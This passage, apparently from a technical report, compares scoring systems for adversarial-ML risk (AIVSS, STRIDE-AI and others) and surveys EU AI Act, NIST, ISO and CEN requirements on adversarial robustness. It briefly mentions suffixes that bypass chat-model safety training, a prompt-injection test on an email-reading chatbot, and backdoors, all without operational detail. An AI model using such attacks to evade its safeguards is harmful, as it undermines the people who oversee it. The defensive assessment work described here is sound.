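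None of the ten risks that OWASP scores is about adversarial perturbations, so an assessor has to supply the base score. Suppose a vision model misreads altered pictures and the flaw has an invented base score of 5.0. That is plausible because a flaw in one of the worked examples scores 5.3. Anyone with an ordinary account can easily exploit that flaw over the network, and it causes only a small loss of integrity.

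If the model only labels photographs, its factors might add up to 2. The score is then 5 + 5 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 5.97, which rounds to 6.0 (Medium). If the same perturbation causes the same error when the model is part of an agent that reads invoices and pays them without approval, the factors might add up to 8. The score is then 5 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 8.88, which rounds to 8.9 (High).

With a threat multiplier of 1.00, the agent would score exactly 9.0, which is Critical. Its rating therefore depends on whether anyone has carried out such an attack for real, and no public report shows this for gradient attacks. Strong defences would lower the agent's score to 5.9 and the photo labeller's to 4.0. The labeller would then score below its CVSS base score, although OWASP describes that score as a floor.

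Assessors can easily disagree on the factors. If one assessor's factors add up to 4 and another's to 6, a gap of only four half-point differences, the same flaw scores 6.9 (Medium) with the first assessor and 7.9 (High) with the second.

### Why averaging these scores is a mistake

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because they are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws by severity but don't measure the distance between them. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't necessarily represent the same extra harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. A system with flaws scored 9.0 and 5.0 has the same average as one with two flaws scored 7.0, but the first may be far more dangerous.

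The guidance also says to treat scores within the same band as equal, so 9.4 and 9.7 are both Critical. In the published examples, seven of the ten core risks are Critical and the other three are High, with the lowest at 7.1. A team that followed the advice could not use the scores to rank the seven Critical risks against each other.

The formula has the same problem as the averages of ordinal scores. It adds half-points for memory, tools and autonomy as if each step were equally dangerous, but the assessor has only ranked the levels of each factor.

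The ten scores also conflict with a December 2025 survey of the project's contributors, who placed the manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions among the most severe risks. The formula gives that risk the lowest score of the ten. OWASP calls the survey "an external validation signal", although the respondents were contributors to the project. Part of the difference may come from the example chosen, in which the manipulated assistant only gives inaccurate answers.

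OWASP is developing a companion method that avoids false arithmetic by leaving out the numbers. Assessors choose from ordered categories and look up the resulting decision in a table. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, has drafted such a table for AIVSS. One category in the table covers systems whose compromise would threaten public safety or an organisation's survival. Someone still has to decide which combinations of categories are urgent, but the table makes each decision visible.

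### STRIDE-AI: are there tools for it?

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts STRIDE, an older checklist of software threats (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege). It multiplies a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5, and rates a score of 20 or more Critical, 12 to 19 High, 6 to 11 Medium and anything lower Low.

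Likelihood depends on how much effort and skill an attack takes. A 5 means automated tools carry out the attack and the attacker needs little expertise. A 1 means the attack takes significant resources and has no public tools, as with weight poisoning.

Suppose a company filters prohibited pictures with a model whose weights are public, and an assessor gives a missed picture an impact of 4. Free toolkits run both FGSM and PGD, so both attacks get a likelihood of 5 and a score of 20 (Critical), although PGD usually does more damage. An assessor who thinks that writing a few lines of Python takes more than minimal expertise would choose a likelihood of 4, lowering each score to 16 (High).

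Weight poisoning gets a likelihood of 1, so its score cannot exceed 5, and even a backdoor with a catastrophic impact is rated Low. If someone published an easy tool for it, the likelihood would rise. At a likelihood of 5, the same backdoor would score 25, the maximum, with no change in the model or the harm.

This application goes beyond what the framework covers. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz recommend a standard toolkit for testing evasion, but none of their six threat types covers a classifier mislabeling an altered image, and they say the framework doesn't yet cover multimodal adversarial attacks. The text suffixes that Zou and colleagues found fit better because they can bypass a chat model's safety training.

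The numbers from 1 to 5 are ordinal too, so multiplying them can produce a ranking that depends on which numbers are used as labels. For example, a threat with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 scores 5 (Low), while one with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3 scores 6 (Medium). If the five levels are relabeled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps them in the same order, the scores become 16 and 8, and the catastrophic but unlikely threat ranks higher. Both sets of labels fit the definitions of the levels equally well.

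The only test so far involved a chatbot built on Llama 3 8B that read customer emails in a sandbox. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time before the researchers added defences and 15% afterwards. (The figures look rounded, since 15% of 150 is 22.5.) They then lowered the likelihood rating from 4 to 2, which cut the score from 20 to 10. But the scale defines likelihood by the tools and skill an attacker needs, and the defences hadn't changed those. The second rating reflects a measured success rate instead, so the two ratings don't measure the same thing. The researchers also describe no new attacks written to get past the defences, and defences usually do worse against an attacker who adapts.

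### The results side by side

The table shows altered inputs next to the closest backdoor case in each scoring system. I have no common scale for the numbers, and dividing each by its maximum wouldn't create one.

| System | Altered inputs | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| CORTEX | 0.653 out of 1 on a general chatbot (Moderate) | 0.756 through training data (High), 0.682 in model files (Moderate) |
| FRAME | 5.984 out of 10 on the review model, zero for white-box attacks if the attacker sees only decisions | 7.0 on the traffic program, 1.502 on product search |
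| AIVSS | 6.0 (Medium) to 8.9 (High), from an invented base of 5.0 | 9.7 (Critical) for a malicious software library, the nearest published example |
| STRIDE-AI | 20 out of 25 with public weights and an invented impact of 4 (Critical) | At most 5 for weight poisoning (Low) |

The order within each row is more informative than the size of the numbers. CORTEX puts backdoors above altered inputs, STRIDE-AI puts weight poisoning far below altered inputs, and in FRAME the order depends on the system, so rescaling the scores can't make them agree.

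Part of the disagreement comes from what each system scores. CORTEX rates a whole category of weakness on a type of product, FRAME rates one attack by one attacker on one system, and AIVSS rates a single flaw in a single agent. The same chatbot could get a Moderate from CORTEX and a High from AIVSS without either assessor making a mistake.

The scores also depend on each system's arithmetic. FRAME multiplies its parts, so the score is zero if the attacker has no access. CORTEX adds its parts, so a general chatbot never scores below 0.4375. The AIVSS score stays at or above the base score unless the company can show that its defences work.

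The systems also differ widely in how much a defence lowers the score. Suppose adversarial training cuts an attack's success rate from 75% to 30%, a 60% reduction. FRAME, as published, cuts the score by 70%, because it multiplies the old score by the remaining 30%. AIVSS allows a reduction of at most 33%. In CORTEX, lowering the residual risk by 60% reduces a general chatbot's score by only about 8%, from 0.653 to 0.599. A company deciding whether robust training is worth the lost accuracy could reach opposite conclusions depending on which system it used.

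### What evidence would validate a score?

A useful score has to be repeatable, so assessors who rate the same systems independently should mostly arrive at the same severity bands. None of the three scoring systems in this section has a published test of this. Such a test would take little effort, and it could show that assessors disagree, since half-point differences on four AIVSS factors are enough to move a flaw from Medium to High.

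Repeatable scores can still be wrong, so they also have to predict how often attacks succeed. To test this, assessors could score a group of systems, seal the results, and have a separate team attack every system with the same time and money. If the scores measure exposure to attack, the team should succeed more often against systems rated High than against those rated Moderate.

Counting real incidents would be a more direct test than hiring a team to attack the systems, but it would require far more systems. If attackers succeed against 10% of High systems and 5% of Moderate systems in a year, a study would need about 430 systems in each band to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a hired team successfully attacks 60% of one group and 30% of the other, about 40 systems in each band would be enough. Unnoticed incidents would make a study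 of real incidents even harder.

The comparison should include a simple rule, such as always ranking decision-based evasion first or sorting systems by how much harm a mistake could do. A formula with dozens of inputs is worth the effort only if it predicts better than such a rule. Tests of exposure don't measure impact, which needs separate evidence, such as losses from past failures.

Two of the projects include plans for some of this work. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz plan to have several assessors score the same cases. OWASP calls its 0.67 limit for strong defences provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

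## What do laws and standards require about adversarial inputs?

The EU AI Act requires providers of certain AI systems to protect them against adversarial inputs, but it sets no minimum robust accuracy. Providers choose the attack, perturbation budget and threshold for their tests and must justify these choices in writing. For most of these systems, the duties start in December 2027 or later.

### Two meanings of "high risk"

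The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what people use it for. The law firm Cuatrecasas describes two groups in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Annex III covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration. Annex I covers systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law. National Law Review's examples of these products include medical devices and machinery.

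In CORTEX and STRIDE-AI, "High" is a rating of a weakness, while "high-risk" under the Act is a legal category for a system. A recruitment tool is high-risk even if every attack on it has failed, and adversarial training won't change that. An app that sorts holiday photos is normally not high-risk, even if PGD fools it every time. The two meanings overlap slightly in CORTEX, because one of its modifiers can reflect a system's legal category.

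### What Article 15 asks for

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lives. The full text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 4 deals with robustness, by which it means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Adversarial inputs come under cybersecurity, in paragraph 5. Systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. Providers must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

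- data poisoning
- poisoning of pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Machine learning researchers usually treat resistance to PGD as a form of robustness, so a provider who reads only paragraph 4 could miss the duty. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to bring the legal terms closer to the research.

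The EU AI Act describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This wording doesn't limit the size of the change to the input or mention gradients, so it covers FGSM noise, printed patches and the hand-altered logos that fooled a phishing detector in 2022. It also covers universal triggers, but backdoor triggers fall under data poisoning or the poisoning of pre-trained components.

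Article 15 contains no test method or pass mark. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and providers to declare accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and Article 13 requires the instructions to give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. But the provider chooses the thresholds, and the attack budget can decide the result. For example, six of the commercial models that Nie and colleagues attacked would, on average, fail a 50% limit on attack success at a budget of 16 levels and pass it at 8.

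### Testing general-purpose models

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, to identify and reduce systemic risks. The category broadly means the most capable models.

In this part of the Act, adversarial testing means roughly red teaming. A company could probably comply by having people and programs write hostile prompts, without ever running PGD on images. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-6 Astra are of this kind. The stated purpose also narrows the duty. It clearly covers a suffix that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, but probably not a perturbation that makes a model mistake a bowl of fruit for a street market.

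### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that, according to the law firm Cooley, entered into force on 27 July 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools
- 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, such as AI in medical devices

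The delay is 16 months for the first group and 12 months for the second. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the amendment did not roll back anything already in force. The testing duty for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, therefore still applies.

### NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks without scoring them

NIST AI 100-2, the March 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, gives companies and regulators a shared vocabulary. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it describes defences and their limits. Each attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, but the identifiers don't rank severity. Model poisoning has three identifiers, one for each kind of harm or route.

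NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is voluntary guidance. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. An assessor can cite the taxonomy to show which attacks a test covered, but not to show that the result was good enough.

NIST's index lists evasion only under predictive AI, such as classifiers. This leaves a gap for chatbots that read pictures, because the nearest entries for generative AI, prompt injection and misaligned outputs, don't quite describe a model that misreads an altered photo. NIST's publication page has noted an error on the index's first page, so anyone copying the identifiers should check for corrections.

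### ISO/IEC standards on robustness and security

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish ISO/IEC 24029, a voluntary series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that gives background on existing methods.

Part 2, from ISO/IEC (2023), covers formal verification. The user writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, for example that a photo of a car keeps its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees. The method then produces a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Each proof covers only one test image. Part 2 includes both natural and adversarial changes, and its first example is two medical scans of the same patient that differ because the patient moves, the lighting changes or the processing adds noise.

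Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, and ISO/IEC closed voting on it in April 2026. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers adversarial examples and has a clause on measuring adversarial robustness. Under the draft, developers must set thresholds before the assessment and justify them. One method measures how far accuracy falls under altered conditions, and the system counts as robust if the drop is below the threshold.

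A limit only on the drop in accuracy can pass a bad model and fail a better one. With a limit of 10 points, the best defended CIFAR-10 classifier would fail, because a strong attack lowers its accuracy from 93.6% to 75.28%. The MobileNetV2 network that Zarras tested would pass against FGSM because it lost only 3 points, but its accuracy was only 18% before the attack. A sensible provider would also set a minimum accuracy under attack.

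The draft also makes a weaker suggestion, which is to treat low entropy, meaning confident predictions, as a sign of robustness. Multiplying the weights and constant of the 3-versus-7 classifier by 10 cuts the entropy for an image that scored 4 from 0.13 bits to almost zero, but leaves the classifier as easy to fool. A test based on confidence alone could therefore pass a model that fails on almost every altered image.

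The newer ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI systems. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October. It aims to help organisations understand the consequences of these threats and how to detect and mitigate them, so it offers guidance rather than a test to pass. An independent commentary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, lists evasion and poisoning among the threats in an earlier draft.

### The European standard for Article 15

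For providers who sell in the EU, the most important document is *prEN 18282*, a draft standard from the two European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, written specifically to support Article 15(5). Once the EU cites a standard of this kind in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

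The draft is much more specific than the Act. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling adversarial attacks. Its clause on adversarial testing covers the choice of attacks, the design of the tests and assumptions about what the attacker knows. Another clause covers acceptance criteria. According to the draft, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and the right level of resilience depends on the system's purpose and setting. This suggests that the criteria will vary by system rather than require a single level of robust accuracy.

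The draft standard defines an adversarial example more narrowly than the Act does, because it requires "a small perturbation". A sticker that covers a tenth of a picture may not qualify. The draft's definition of model evasion is broader and would include the sticker, so a provider who tests only small L∞ changes could miss attacks that the standard covers.

The standard may be published late. The committee was due to submit the draft for public comment in August 2025 but did so on 7 May 2026. Comments closed on 6 July, according to the Serbian standards body's page *naSRPS EN 18282* (ISS, 2026). Publication is planned for 12 January 2027. Another delay of the same length would move that to late September, about ten weeks before the first duties apply.

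To save time, the standards bodies may skip the final vote if responses to the draft are positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then deal with the comments in the next version. The first version could therefore be published with known problems.

ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, adopted EN 304 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), in December 2025. The standard's 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. It defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to make a model err with specially crafted inputs, and Principle 9 calls for "appropriate testing and evaluation". A separate ETSI report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024), includes adversarial attacks among its testing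 techniques.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Names adversarial inputs? | Demands a test? | Sets a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Not itself, but Article 9 does | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Law, applies now | Requires adversarial testing | Yes | No |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Published, voluntary | Yes | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published, voluntary | Yes | Describes how to prove a property | The user defines the property |
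| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | Yes | Yes, for those who adopt it | The developer sets it |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published, voluntary | Evasion, in an earlier draft | No, it gives guidance | No |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Yes | Yes | Has acceptance criteria that depend on the system |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Yes | Calls for appropriate testing | No single figure |

### What the maker of a medical image classifier would document

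Suppose a company sells software that flags possible tumours in chest X-rays. If the software is a medical device that needs an outside conformity assessment, as diagnostic software usually does, the Act treats it as high-risk and the duties start on 2 August 2028. The draft European standard has six headings for documentation, and the company could fill them in as follows:

- Circumstances: which scanners and patients the software is for, who can send it images, and whether a radiologist also reads each scan.
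- Vulnerabilities: the model builds on a published image encoder, so attackers could compute perturbations on that encoder, and some training images came from public collections.
- Threats: someone alters a scan to support an insurance claim, or slips poisoned images into a public collection.
- Risks: how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, with the evidence for both.
- Measures and testing: the defences, the attacks tried, the budget, what the attacker knew, the thresholds and the results.
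- Instructions for use: accuracy, known limits, and what hospital staff should do when they suspect that someone has altered an image.

The company also needs to justify its perturbation budget, the largest change it allows to each pixel. Medical scans often have 4,096 brightness levels instead of 256, so the usual budget of 8/255 would allow a change of about 128 levels. The company would have to check whether a radiologist would notice that change, which depends on the scan. It should also test ordinary variation, such as a patient who has moved or a noisy detector, separately and in combination. The ISO/IEC draft requires both, and it also requires developers to consider the effects of converting a model to lower numerical precision for deployment.

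A checklist is poor evidence that a model can withstand adversarial inputs. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no items such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A company could answer yes even if its tests showed that PGD defeats the model every time.

The hardest decision to document is whether to use adversarial training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary model finds 92% of tumours in unaltered scans and 60% in attacked ones, while an adversarially trained version finds 85% and 78%. If the detection rate may fall by at most 10 points under attack, only the adversarially trained version passes. But it misses 7 more of every 100 tumours in unaltered scans. It finds more tumours overall only if attackers alter more than 28% of the scans that show one, which is very unlikely in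 a hospital.

A provider could reasonably keep the ordinary model and defend the images instead. The scanner could digitally sign each file, so that the software rejects any scan altered afterward. This would stop perturbations added in storage or in transit, but not poisoned training data or altered scans from clinics whose equipment can't sign files. The draft standard lets providers use alternative measures when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as they justify this in the technical documentation. The provider would need to record how much accuracy the model would have lost through adversarial training, which attacks signatures don't stop, and who reads the unsigned scans.
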